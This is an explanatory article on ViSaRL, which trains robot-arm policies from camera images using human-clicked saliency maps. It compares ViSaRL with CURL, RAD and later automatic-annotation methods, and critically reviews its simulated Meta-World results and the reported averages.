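# ViSaRL: teaching robots where to look with human saliency maps

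## The problem of learning from pixels, and what ViSaRL proposes

ViSaRL (Visual Saliency-Guided Reinforcement Learning) is a method for training robots that act on camera images. Anthony Liang, Jesse Thomason and Erdem Bıyık of the University of Southern California (USC) published it in 2024. A person marks the parts of a few images that matter for a task. If the robot has to put an apple in a bowl, for example, the person marks the apple and the bowl. These marks help train the neural network that processes every later image for the robot. The method belongs to robot learning, the branch of robotics in which machines learn skills from data or practice instead of following a hand-written program.

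### From camera image to action

At each moment, a learning robot receives an observation. In *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025), a dissertation on robot arms, the observation consists of camera images and the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, called proprioception. A function called the policy maps the observation to the next action, such as a small movement of the hand.

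The encoder is a neural network between the camera and the policy that turns images into a short list of numbers, called a representation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) used three successive colour frames as each input, because a single frame shows where a limb is but not how fast it is moving. At 84 by 84 pixels per frame, each input contained 63,504 numbers, which their encoder reduced to 50. The policy doesn't receive any information the encoder leaves out, so its performance depends a good deal on what the encoder keeps.

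There are two main ways to obtain the policy. In reinforcement learning (RL) the robot, or a simulated one, tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, which Laskin and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. They used soft actor-critic (SAC) to learn control from images, and ViSaRL's simulated experiments use it too. SAC trains the policy alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. The critic learns by comparing its estimate with the reward received plus its own estimate for the next step. If the encoder has no other training signal, it has to learn how to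 use all 63,504 inputs from a signal derived from this discrepancy.

Behaviour cloning is a form of imitation learning, or learning from demonstrations, that needs no reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents it as supervised learning in which an expert performs the task, a recording pairs each situation with the expert's action, and training adjusts the policy to match the recorded actions as closely as possible. Behaviour cloning learns the policy directly, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to recover a reward function, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. But behaviour cloning optimises agreement with the expert, which is only a proxy for success at the task. Despite its name, ViSaRL works with imitation learning as well as RL. The paper uses RL in simulation and imitation learning on a real arm.

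### Why most of the picture gets in the way

A robot arm might have to pick up an apple from a cluttered table and place it in a bowl. In its 224 by 224 pixel camera image, the apple, bowl and gripper might cover about 6% of the pixels. The rest shows the tabletop, the wall, a mug, some shadows and the upper part of the arm. A cloud passing the window changes nearly every pixel value but not the right action, while the apple rolling two centimetres changes only a few hundred pixels but requires a different action. The number of pixels that change is therefore a poor guide to how much the change matters, and a network that starts with no knowledge of the task has to learn from experience which changes are important.

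That takes a lot of experience. In an October 2024 post on the blog of the USC Robotics and Autonomous Systems Center, Liang wrote that a simple pick-and-place skill takes hundreds of demonstrations, or hours to days of training in simulation, partly because of background objects and shifting light in the images. The learned policy can also be brittle. If the mug stood just left of the bowl in every demonstration, a policy could use the mug's position to guide the arm and still reproduce every recorded action. If the mug is then moved, the arm goes to the wrong place. Researchers call this causal confusion, where the policy relies on something that accompanies the right action in the training data but does not cause it.

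A control algorithm can learn much more slowly from images than from exact measurements of the same scene. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) compared two versions of SAC on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks, each with a top score of about 1,000. One version received pixels, and the other received the true state of the simulation, such as joint positions and velocities. After 500,000 steps of practice at making a two-legged figure walk, the pixel version scored 42 and the state version scored 948. The gap was narrowest for swinging up a pole on a cart, where the scores were 419 and 848.

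Clutter is not the only cause of these gaps. The simulated scenes are fairly plain, and an agent that works from pixels also has to infer joint angles and speeds from flat pictures. Marking the important region would help the agent find the leg, but would help much less with judging its angle. Laskin and colleagues give more direct evidence of misplaced attention. They plotted where activity was strongest in the last convolutional layer of a trained encoder, and in a task with a running cheetah, some of that activity was on the stars in the background. They thought this was likely to harm performance, which is plausible, but high activity at a spot does not prove that the policy used it.

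Sample efficiency describes how little interaction with its environment an agent needs to reach a given performance. Poor sample efficiency means more computing time in simulation, and it can make a method impractical on real robots. Srinivas and colleagues point to an earlier robotic grasping project that needed a farm of robot arms collecting data for several months.

### Two earlier remedies: CURL and RAD

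ViSaRL contrasts its method with two approaches from 2020 that both try to learn a better encoder from the same images without human annotation.

CURL (Contrastive Unsupervised Representations for Reinforcement Learning) gives the encoder a second exercise alongside the reward. From each observation in a batch the program cuts two random crops, each 84 by 84 pixels out of an original 100 by 100, using the same cut for all frames in the stack. The encoder turns the first crop into a vector q, the query. A slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the second into a vector k₊, the matching key, and turns crops of the other observations into wrong keys k₁, k₂ and so on. The similarity of a query and a key is qᵀWk, where W is a matrix that the system learns, and training pushes up the quantity

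exp(qᵀWk₊) / [exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ)].

This is the probability of picking the right key out of the whole set. To raise it, the encoder has to keep whatever distinguishes one moment from another and ignore the crop's position. Training an encoder this way is called contrastive learning. But this training doesn't take the task into account. A swinging lamp distinguishes one moment from the next as well as a swinging leg does, so any emphasis on the leg has to come from the reward signal, which trains the same encoder.

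RAD (Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data) drops the second exercise. It randomly alters the images before the RL algorithm uses them and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Laskin and colleagues tried ten alterations, including random crops, rotations, small blacked-out patches and colour jitter, which adds noise to the colours. Because the policy is trained to get reward on the altered images, it gains little from features that the alterations scramble. Random cropping worked best by far on the walking task. A crop both shifts the picture and hides its border, so the team tested the two effects separately. The benefit came from the shift, while hiding part of the image made little difference.

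The scores below are those that Laskin and colleagues report after 500,000 steps.

| Task | SAC from pixels | CURL | RAD | SAC from true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 192 | 926 | 947 | 923 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 419 | 845 | 863 | 848 |
| Reacher, easy | 145 | 929 | 955 | 923 |
| Cheetah, run | 197 | 518 | 728 | 795 |
| Walker, walk | 42 | 902 | 918 | 948 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 312 | 959 | 974 | 974 |

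RAD outperforms CURL on all six tasks. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to RAD optimising only the task reward, whereas CURL optimises two objectives. They add that CURL may still be more useful where rewards are scarce, since it can train an encoder without any reward.

These results make a third remedy harder to justify, because in plain simulated scenes, with enough training, random image shifts already close most of the gap between learning from pixels and learning from the true state. There is still room for improvement early in training and in scenes that contain more than a single body and an empty floor. After 100,000 steps on the walking task, for example, RAD had reached 504, compared with 891 from the true state.

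Both methods also lack information about what matters in an image. Each random alteration assumes that something does not matter, and the assumption can be wrong. Laskin and colleagues tested RAD on BigFish, a game in which a fish must eat smaller fish and the test levels look different from the training levels. With 200 training levels, random crops raised the test score from 4.3 to 6.7, while colour jitter cut it to 1.5. The best choice varies from one environment to the next. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark that still uses RAD as a point of comparison, settled on grayscale conversion and shuffled colour channels after preliminary experiments. Those alterations would work badly for a robot that has to pick a red block out of a group. Choosing an alteration is therefore already a way for a person to inform the encoder, but the alteration treats every part of the image alike, so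 it cannot single out an object.

### Saliency maps, and ViSaRL's use of them

A saliency map can single out an object. It is a grid with the same height and width as the image, and each pixel has a value between 0 and 1 showing how much that pixel matters. For the apple task, a sensible map has high values on the apple, the bowl and the tip of the gripper, and values near zero on the wall.

In machine learning, saliency maps are mostly used to explain a network after training, and making one doesn't change the network. A researcher calculates how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel and displays the results as a heatmap. Others have done this for agents that play Atari games, and a similar plot showed that the cheetah encoder was responding to the stars.

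ViSaRL reverses the order. The map comes from a person, before the policy has learned anything, and is used to train the encoder. It also contains different information from an explanatory map. An explanatory map of the cheetah encoder should highlight the stars, because the encoder responded to them, but a person marking the same image for the same task would leave them blank. In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık class their maps as top-down because they depend on the task as well as the image. A person would mark the same tabletop differently for lifting a red block than for putting an apple in a bowl. The closest earlier work they name had already used saliency in training, as an extra objective while the policy learns, whereas ViSaRL builds it into the representation.

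The research question on the *ViSaRL* project page is "Can human visual attention help agents perform visual control tasks?" The hypothesis is that it can. This requires people to mark the regions that a robot's policy needs, and an encoder that learns from the marks to retain more of what is useful in those regions than it otherwise would. Either assumption could fail on its own. In a blog post for the USC Robotics and Autonomous Systems Center, Liang supports the hypothesis with a point from neuroscience, that people picking something up attend selectively to the target and the grasp point. This is a good reason to try the idea but weaker evidence that it works, since a robot arm with one fixed camera may need different cues from a person with two moving eyes.

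The method has three stages. First, for each task, a person clicks on the important parts of a few images, and a network called the saliency predictor learns from these examples to produce saliency maps for new images. Second, the predictor labels a large collection of images from the robot's environment, and an encoder trains on the images and their maps together. Finally, a policy learns to act on the encoder's output, either by RL or from demonstrations.

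Liang and colleagues report that ViSaRL raises the success rate on four simulated robot-arm tasks by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with the same type of encoder without saliency. According to the abstract, reproduced by Chan (2024) in *USC at the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS)*, the method also nearly doubles the success rate on a real robot.

### Origins

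ViSaRL first appeared as a short workshop paper, which covered only the four simulated tasks and gave Bıyık's affiliation as the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Liang's CV lists it as a spotlight talk at the Pretraining for Robotics workshop, held on 29 May 2023 at ICRA, a large annual robotics conference. According to the workshop's page, hosted by Microsoft, submissions were limited to four pages, there were no formal proceedings, and the top 15% of papers received spotlight talks. A longer version, which added the real-robot experiments and tests under changed backgrounds, was posted to the preprint server arXiv in March 2024. IROS, the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems, accepted the paper that June, according to Liang's homepage, and Chan lists its presentation in Abu Dhabi for 16 October 2024.

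By then Bıyık was at USC, where Bıyık and Stephen Tu were Liang's doctoral advisors. Bıyık's group, the USC LiraLab, studies how robots can learn from people through the "different forms of information they leak or explicitly provide". ViSaRL uses mouse clicks, which people provide explicitly. In a blog post, Liang names eye movements as a next step, and those would be closer to leaked information.

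## What the person provides, and how a few marked images become many

### Marking an image

ViSaRL's annotation tool is a web page that shows one frame at a time. The annotator clicks the pixels that seem relevant to the task. For a robot arm, these are usually on the gripper (especially its tip), the object it has to move, and the goal location.

A bare click would mark only one pixel, so the program spreads it into a smooth patch. Liang and colleagues centre a Gaussian, or bell curve, on each click, with a width (standard deviation) of σ = 10 pixels on an image of 256 by 256 pixels. If the peak has the value 1, a pixel at distance d from the click gets the value

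exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The value is about 0.61 at 10 pixels from the click, 0.14 at 20 and 0.01 at 30. The part of the patch above 0.5 is about 24 pixels across and covers 0.7% of the image. A click that is a few pixels off therefore does little harm, but the mark on a thin drawer handle is several times as wide as the handle.

Earlier annotation tools took more work. One had people click on segments of each image, but its designers first had to check the segments and combine those that belonged to the same object. Another smoothed its maps by averaging the marks of several annotators. ViSaRL uses a single annotator and smooths the marks with a Gaussian. This takes less work, but a Gaussian can't correct an error of judgement, such as failing to click the goal, as a second annotator might.

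In the workshop paper, Liang and colleagues report that the annotator marked 30 randomly selected frames for each simulated task. Each frame took about 25 clicks and 30 seconds to a minute, so a task took roughly 750 clicks and 15 to 30 minutes. The real-robot tasks used only 10 frames each, which would take 5 to 10 minutes at the same speed. Marking every image by hand would be impractical, since the workshop version trained its encoder on 200,000 images, which would have taken one person at least 1,600 hours.

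Liang and colleagues call their maps "fixation-based", a term for maps of where a person's eyes are likely to rest. But the clicks record what the person judged relevant, which can differ from where they looked. Someone might glance at a bright mug and never click it, or click the gripper after barely looking at it. Clicks on separate still frames also don't record attention moving from the apple to the bowl, as an eye tracker would. However, Admoni (2022), in *Eye Gaze in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describes gaze as a noisy signal that serves several functions besides attention.

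Bıyık has tended to describe this work in terms of gaze. *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, Bıyık's summary of a conference talk, presents ViSaRL as part of an effort at "modeling humans' gaze". In *Robot Learning with Minimal Human Feedback* (2025), the abstract of another talk, Bıyık includes "natural eye gaze" among the kinds of feedback that can train a robot from very little human input. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık cites ViSaRL and GABRIL, a later method that uses recorded gaze, as examples of "almost-no-effort" feedback that improves the data efficiency of imitation learning by more than 25%. "Almost-no-effort" better describes an eye tracker running during a demonstration than ViSaRL, whose annotator stops to make hundreds of clicks.

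### Attention and other kinds of human feedback

Liang and colleagues list saliency maps alongside other kinds of input that a person can give a robot. In a reward sketch, the person continuously indicates how far the robot has progressed towards its goal. In a feature trace, the person guides the arm from a place where some property, such as closeness to a laptop, is strong to a place where it is weak, and the robot learns to measure that property. An abstract trajectory outlines a task for a simplified body, and the robot has to translate the outline into its own movements.

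The fourth is the scaled comparison, which Bıyık helped to develop. In the system that Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, describe, a person watches two robot trajectories, P and Q, and moves a slider to a value ψ between −1 (a strong preference for Q) and 1 (a strong preference for P). The reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, w · φ(P), and the robot has to find the weights w. If the person merely chose P, the robot could infer only that w · (φ(P) − φ(Q)) is at least zero. A slider value strictly between the two ends gives an equation, at least for a person who makes no errors:

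w · (φ(P) − φ(Q)) = ψβ.

Here β is the difference in reward at which that person pushes the slider all the way. An equation rules out many more candidate weights than an inequality does. In two user studies with a real robot, Wilde and colleagues found evidence that the slider made learning more effective.

Liang and colleagues argue that marking saliency takes people less effort because they don't have to work with abstract concepts like rewards and task features, or watch and compare long trajectories. The point about watching has some indirect support. Bıyık reports that verbal corrections, for which a person watches one trajectory at a time, made preference learning almost twice as fast in clock time as pairwise comparisons. But the person giving a verbal correction can also choose which aspect of the behaviour to change, so the shorter viewing time may explain only part of the gain.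 No user study tests the argument for saliency itself. Liang and colleagues timed their annotator but did not compare the effort with other methods, and in the workshop paper they left to future work a study of annotation interfaces with many participants.

Ease of use is in any case only half of the comparison, because these signals carry different information. A preference between two trajectories changes the system's estimate of the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such choices, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

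exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)],

and the system shifts its belief towards reward functions R that make the person's actual choices likely. A comparison therefore indicates which behaviour is better. A saliency map indicates where to look and leaves the reward unchanged. Suppose that one robot has to put an apple in a bowl and another has to take it out. An annotator could sensibly mark the apple, bowl and gripper in both cases, and the two maps would be identical. Similarly, a mark on a wine glass could mean that the robot should grasp it or that it should keep away. The reward or the demonstrations have to settle this, so saliency can supplement the other kinds of feedback but can't replace them.

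### The saliency predictor

The saliency predictor extends the annotator's marks to all the other images. Liang and colleagues use an existing network, PiCANet, which Liu, Han and Yang (2017) designed to detect the salient objects in a picture. Whether a pixel belongs to such an object depends on its surroundings, but not all of the surroundings help. PiCANet therefore computes a weight for every location in each pixel's context and uses the weights to combine the features at those locations. The context can be the whole image (the global form), which helps to contrast an object with its background, or a nearby region (the local form), which helps to give the parts of one object similar values.

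For the workshop version, Liang and colleagues removed the global layers, which cut the time per frame from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds with little loss of quality. The speed matters because the full method needs a map for every new frame while the policy is learning. Over a million steps, the length of simulated training in the 2024 paper, the predictor would take about 3 hours instead of about 28.

Each task needs a newly trained predictor. When Liang and colleagues tried a pretrained PiCANet without training it further on their marks, it failed to identify the task-relevant regions. This is understandable, since a drawer handle, for example, is small and matters only because of the task. Training on so few images risks overfitting, where the network memorises its examples, so the team also flipped the images at random and varied their colours.

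They measured the predictor's quality in two ways. For the F-measure, they first turned each map into a yes-or-no mask. Precision is the share of the predicted salient pixels that the person's mask also contains, and recall is the share of the person's salient pixels that the predictor finds. The F-measure combines them as

F = (1 + ζ²) × precision × recall / (ζ² × precision + recall), with ζ² = 0.3.

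This choice of ζ² favors precision over recall. A predictor with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 scores 0.81, while one with the two values swapped scores 0.65. This preference is debatable for a robot, because leaving out the handle could be worse than marking some extra tabletop.

The other measure, mean absolute error, is the average difference per pixel between the predicted map and the person's map. On held-out images, the predictor reached an F-measure of 0.78 and a mean absolute error of 0.004, averaged across tasks. The error is small partly because most of each map is close to zero. On a frame with one isolated click, an entirely blank prediction would have an error of just under 0.01. A blank prediction would have a larger error on frames with 25 clicks, so 0.004 is a good result for them, but the F-measure is a better guide to whether the marks are in the right place.

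The workshop paper also includes a test of how the number of marked images affects the predictor:

| Marked images | Mean absolute error | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.798 |
| 10 | 0.0063 | 0.795 |
| 20 | 0.0053 | 0.801 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | 0.801 |

The F-measure barely changes, so five images seem to be enough to find the right regions, and more images mainly improve the exact values within and around them. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because elsewhere the workshop paper reports an error of 0.0032, not 0.0020, for a PiCANet trained from scratch on what appears to be the same 30 images. Liang and colleagues also did not train robots with predictors based on 5 and 30 images, so the test does not show whether the difference in map quality affects the robots' success.

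Two other predictors, DeepGaze II and DeepGaze IIE, did worse than PiCANet. Both model where people look in pictures. Their F-measures were 0.714 and 0.728, against 0.797 for PiCANet, and their errors were roughly five to nine times as large. Training a pretrained PiCANet on the task's marks gave an F-measure of 0.801, almost the same as training from scratch, so pretraining on what generally catches the eye added very little to the task-specific marks.

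All of these figures come from small test sets. The team used 80% of the marked frames for training and 20% for testing, or 24 training images and 6 test images per simulated task. A predictor that failed on one frame in ten would get through six random test images without a failure about half the time. The test images also come from the same environment as the training images, and the interface was built around one annotator's marks. The scores are good evidence that the predictor can reproduce that person's judgement on ordinary frames of a familiar scene, but weak evidence about rare situations, such as the arm hiding the handle, or about whether another person would have clicked the same places.

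### Replacing the annotator

Fifteen minutes of clicking is little work for one task but adds up for a robot that has to learn hundreds. One reason Liang and colleagues gave in 2024 for using human marks was that even state-of-the-art vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text, failed to identify the task-relevant regions. By November 2025, Bıyık's group and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, were using a vision-language model in place of the human annotator.

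Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, split the job between several programs instead of asking one model for a map:

1. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL receives 25 evenly spaced frames from a demonstration. It writes a summary of the task and scene, and lists the objects that might appear.
2. An object detector, Grounding DINO, searches every frame for the listed objects and draws boxes around them. A matching algorithm links overlapping boxes in successive frames, so that each object keeps its identity.
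3. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model gets the current frame, the expert's action, the summary and the list of objects. It picks out those that matter for the action. A pedestrian on the road stays in, for example, and one on the pavement drops out.
4. The program places a Gaussian at the centre of each remaining object, and adds fainter, wider ones for its positions in the previous four frames.

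In the driving experiments, the Gaussian for the current frame has a width of 15 pixels. The Gaussian from four frames earlier has a width of about 37 pixels and roughly a quarter of the weight. The finished maps guide behaviour cloning through attention regularisation, which penalises activity outside the marked regions during training, so the policy needs no maps afterwards.

Gong and colleagues tested AutoFocus-IL in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a score that combines success, safety and efficiency. On routes from the training data, AutoFocus-IL scored 62.4 and plain behaviour cloning 47.8. On new routes, the scores were 30.2 and 12.2. AutoFocus-IL also scored higher than several methods that used recorded human gaze, but its lead over the best of them was only about two points, less than the standard error of its own scores. It is safer to conclude that the automatic maps did about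 as well as gaze.

Much of the gain depended on blending maps over time. With maps built from each frame separately, the scores were only 49.8 on familiar routes and 16.0 on new ones, not far above plain behaviour cloning. Gong and colleagues note that earlier frames make up for objects the detector misses in the current one. A careful human annotator would need this correction less, but ViSaRL can't benefit from it because it computes each map from a single frame.

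The team ran ten trials on a real WidowX robot arm in each of four settings, with 100 demonstrations per setting. Some settings had distractors, which were irrelevant objects in the background.

| Task | AutoFocus-IL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Lift carrot | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Lift carrot, distractors | 7/10 | 1/10 |
| Pull pot | 8/10 | 2/10 |
| Pull pot, distractors | 6/10 | 0/10 |
| Total | 28/40 | 8/40 |

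The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The robot experiment shows that automatic maps are much better than none, but it doesn't show how they compare with human-marked maps, because it didn't test any.

The system also did not work on the arm straight away. Grounding DINO failed to detect the gripper, so the team had to fine-tune another detector, YOLO, to find it. Fine-tuning a detector normally requires labelled images, so this step may have brought back some of the manual work. The gripper is also among the first things that a ViSaRL annotator would click. In addition, the vision-language model assesses relevance only when the set of objects changes, so the map may not change if a pedestrian who is already in view steps into the road.

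The 2024 and 2025 findings are compatible. Qwen2.5-VL did not have to draw a map because a separate detector located the objects, and it was given the whole demonstration and the expert's action. The models had also improved by then, and no experiment shows which of these explanations accounts for the different findings. Gong and colleagues describe manual saliency labels as costly and prone to error. At ViSaRL's scale the cost is modest, and a person can click the handle of a pot, whereas the automatic system marks the centre of the detector's box. The case for automation is stronger for long and varied demonstrations such as driving, where performance kept improving until about 75% of the frames had maps.

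Another way to do without the annotator is to learn from the reward where to look. Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, start from the idea that if two similar-looking situations lead to different returns (total rewards), whatever distinguishes them probably matters for the task. Their system gives more weight to one oval region of the encoder's output, which five numbers describe. During training it takes a stored observation a and looks among its closest matches for one with a higher return, p, and one with a lower return, n. It then adjusts the region to reduce

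max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m),

where D measures how different two observations are after the weighting and m is a fixed margin. The quantity reaches zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least m, so the region has to settle on details that separate good outcomes from bad ones.

Lee and colleagues tested this on simulated arm tasks and counted the steps needed to reach 50% success. The system did best at poking a cube, where it was 2.52 times as sample-efficient as the same RL algorithm without attention. On easy tasks such as pushing a cube, learning from returns added little to the attention region alone. The extra computation cut training steps per second by about a third, but the agent still reached 50% success in 20% less time on a harder pushing task.

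A single region poorly suits a task like putting an apple in a bowl, where a person would mark two separate places. The method also needs returns that vary. If nearly every attempt fails and earns nothing, there are no better and worse outcomes to contrast, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the signal becomes uninformative. Human marks should have their clearest advantage in this case, because they are available before the robot's first success. ViSaRL's simulated arm tasks don't test this, because they come from Meta-World, which Lee and colleagues cite as a benchmark that rewards partial progress.

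## How saliency enters the encoder, and what it adds in simulation

### From stored images to a policy

Once the saliency predictor can mark new images, its maps still have to reach the policy. Liang and colleagues describe the full procedure as an algorithm with three networks: the saliency predictor g, the encoder f and the policy π.

1. Any policy, even a random one, moves the robot while the program stores the camera images.
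2. The predictor g trains on N randomly chosen images that the annotator has marked, then produces a map g(I) for every stored image I.
3. The encoder f trains on the pairs of images and maps.
4. RL begins. At each step, g computes a map g(o) for the current image o, f turns the pair into a representation z = f(o, g(o)), and the policy draws an action from π(a | z). The RL algorithm then adjusts π and leaves g and f as they are.

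In simulation the RL algorithm is SAC. Besides reward, it maximises a bonus for unpredictability, α times the entropy of the policy's choices, which keeps the agent trying different actions. In symbols, the discrepancy that trains its critic Q is

(Q(z, a) − [r + γV(z′)])²,

where z′ represents the next image and V(z′) is the estimated value from there, including the bonus. The policy then shifts towards actions that Q rates highly. The million training steps came in episodes of 500, or about 2,000 attempts at each task.

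The map g(o) comes from the same image the encoder receives, so it adds no new information about the scene. The predictor's weights store the person's judgement, and the map shows which parts of the image that person would mark. Given enough experience, a network without the map could in principle learn the same thing from rewards, so saliency should mainly speed up learning.

### Three ways to give saliency to a convolutional network

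Liang and colleagues first tried saliency with a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns. Their CNN has 11 layers and learns together with the policy, so this version skips step 3. It received one of four inputs:

- the RGB image alone
- the saliency map alone
- the RGB image multiplied by the map, so that a pixel with saliency 0.14 keeps 14% of its brightness and most of the background turns black
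- the RGB image with the map as a fourth channel, next to red, green and blue

They tested these on four tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm. The arm had to reach a target, open a drawer, turn on a faucet or open a door, and object and goal positions changed at random in every episode. The success rates below are percentages, averaged over 50 attempts and three seeds (training runs from different random starting points). The averages in the bottom row are recalculated from the task scores.

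| Task | RGB | Saliency only | RGB × saliency | RGB + saliency channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 40 | 4 | 38 | 52 |
| Drawer Open | 18 | 4 | 10 | 48 |
| Faucet Open | 82 | 2 | 72 | 86 |
| Door Open | 42 | 10 | 22 | 48 |
| Average | 45.5 | 5 | 35.5 | 58.5 |

Saliency alone almost always fails. Liang and colleagues suggest that the map doesn't show the exact orientation of the robot's hand, which fine control requires. That can't be the whole explanation, because the actions in these tasks only move the hand in three directions and open or close the gripper, without ever rotating the hand. A more basic problem is probably that smooth patches look alike. In the reaching task, a map with one patch on the hand and another on the target gives little indication of which is which.

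Multiplying the image by the map restores the colours inside the patches and raises success to 35.5%, still 10 points below the result with the untouched image. Liang and colleagues suggest that the encoder has difficulty distinguishing similarly masked images. Multiplication also makes the predictor's mistakes permanent: if the predictor misses the drawer handle, the handle turns black and the encoder cannot recover it.

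Adding the saliency map as an extra channel avoids this, since the encoder still receives the full image and can learn how much to rely on the map. This was the best CNN input on all four tasks. The paper states that it improves success by more than 10% on every task, but the gains are 12, 30, 4 and 6 percentage points, and on Faucet Open the gain is below 10% even in relative terms. The 30-point gain, more than half of the total, is on Drawer Open, where the plain RGB result was also the least certain (18% ± 25).

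These scores are best compared with one another, not with results from other papers. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that the benchmark's reward functions had changed without documentation, and that this alone could change results substantially. One multi-task algorithm had a success rate of 61.4% with the old rewards and 83.2% with the new ones. The ViSaRL paper doesn't specify which version it used.

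### MultiMAE: learning by filling in the gaps

The full method replaces the CNN with a Transformer, a network that works on a set of vectors called tokens and lets each token draw on information from the others. Its training follows *MultiMAE* (Bachmann, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2022), which extends the masked autoencoder. A masked autoencoder hides most of an image and learns to rebuild the hidden parts from the rest. *MultiMAE* does this with several kinds of image at once. It used colour, depth and object categories, while ViSaRL uses colour and saliency.

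In the workshop paper by Liang and colleagues, each image is 64 by 64 pixels and is divided into 64 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Each patch becomes one token, so the RGB image and the saliency map together give 128 tokens. During pretraining, the encoder receives only 32 of these tokens, and the other 96 are hidden.

ViSaRL decides how to split the 32 visible tokens between the two inputs before it picks the patches. Following Bachmann and colleagues, it draws the split at random, with every proportion equally likely. About two times in three, this leaves one input with at most 10 visible tokens, and sometimes with almost none, so the network has to work out most of that input from the other. If the 32 tokens were instead drawn at random from all 128, each input would nearly always have between 11 and 21.

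Each input has its own decoder, a smaller network that rebuilds it. The saliency decoder starts with the visible saliency tokens and a placeholder for every hidden one. It uses cross-attention to compare these with all the encoded tokens, including the colour tokens, and takes in information from those that match best. It then predicts the hidden patches. Bachmann and colleagues count errors only on hidden patches, so copying the visible ones doesn't reduce the error.

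If the colour patches around a drawer handle are visible but the saliency map there is hidden, the encoder has to represent the handle as different from the drawer front to predict high saliency in the right place. An RGB-only autoencoder also has to rebuild the handle, but nothing in its training leads it to treat the handle differently from any other small grey object. The annotator's judgement can therefore shape the encoder's features before the robot has received any reward. On the project page, Liang and colleagues report that reconstructions remain very accurate even when few patches of one input are visible. This is less impressive for saliency, because the hidden map is itself the output of a network whose only input was the colour image.

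### What the frozen encoder passes on

After pretraining, the encoder's weights stay fixed, or frozen. Nothing is hidden any more, so all 128 tokens go in. The policy receives their average,

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂₈) / 128,

where hᵢ is the encoded version of token i. Liang and colleagues also tried a separate learned token that summarises the whole image, with similar results.

The average gives a token on the wall as much weight as a token on the handle. It can also blur where things are, which later work suggests can hurt performance. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, compared ways to summarise the output of a convolutional encoder in imitation learning. On three simulated tasks, averaging the strength of each visual feature over the image gave a success rate of 81.1%, while recording each feature's average position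 gave 90.0% with an eighth as many numbers. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, averaging did better, succeeding 7.3% of the time compared with 4.7% for recording positions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an encoder that had already shrunk the image too far.

Their result doesn't carry over directly to ViSaRL, because MultiMAE adds a position code to every token, and some of that information can survive the averaging. But a frozen encoder can't adapt if the average loses something the policy needs. One remedy is to keep the encoder frozen and train the step that combines its tokens. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) does this with a learned query vector q. Each token gets a weight that depends on how well it matches q, and the policy receives the weighted sum. The weights are learned from the demonstrations, without human marks. On ten Meta-World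 tasks, this made policies much more robust to new lighting and tabletop textures than standard ways of combining tokens. No experiment compares this method with saliency or combines the two, so it is unclear how much of ViSaRL's benefit could come from combining the tokens better, without an annotator.

### Results on the four arm tasks

Liang and colleagues compared three versions of the Transformer encoder. One used only RGB throughout. Another used saliency in pretraining but only RGB during RL, so the predictor didn't have to run on every new frame. The full method used RGB and saliency throughout. The table again shows success rates in per cent, with recalculated averages.

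| Task | RGB | Saliency in pretraining only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50 | 48 | 62 |
| Drawer Open | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Faucet Open | 18 | 40 | 62 |
| Door Open | 36 | 52 | 64 |
| Average | 47 | 57 | 70.5 |

The paper reports the full method's average in simulation as 65%, but the method's four task scores average 70.5%. The gain over RGB is therefore about 23 points, not the 18 that the paper and its publicity give. The workshop paper contains the same error. A wrong task score could explain the mismatch, but this is unlikely because the same four scores appear in a separate table of the final paper.

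The size of each gain is uncertain because the experiments used only three seeds, whereas Laskin and colleagues averaged their main results over ten. If the margins printed beside the scores are standard errors across seeds, like those in the paper's learning curves, the full method's gain of 23.5 points has a standard error of about 6.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is weaker for using saliency only in pretraining (a gain of 10 points, with a standard error of about 7) and for adding a saliency channel to the CNN (13 points, with a standard error of about 8).

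On every task, the full method also beats the version that uses saliency only in pretraining. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the new situations that arise during RL, where an encoder that learned about saliency from stored images may not pick out what matters. The full method is instead given a saliency map for each new image. This explanation assumes that the saliency predictor generalises to new images better than the encoder does.

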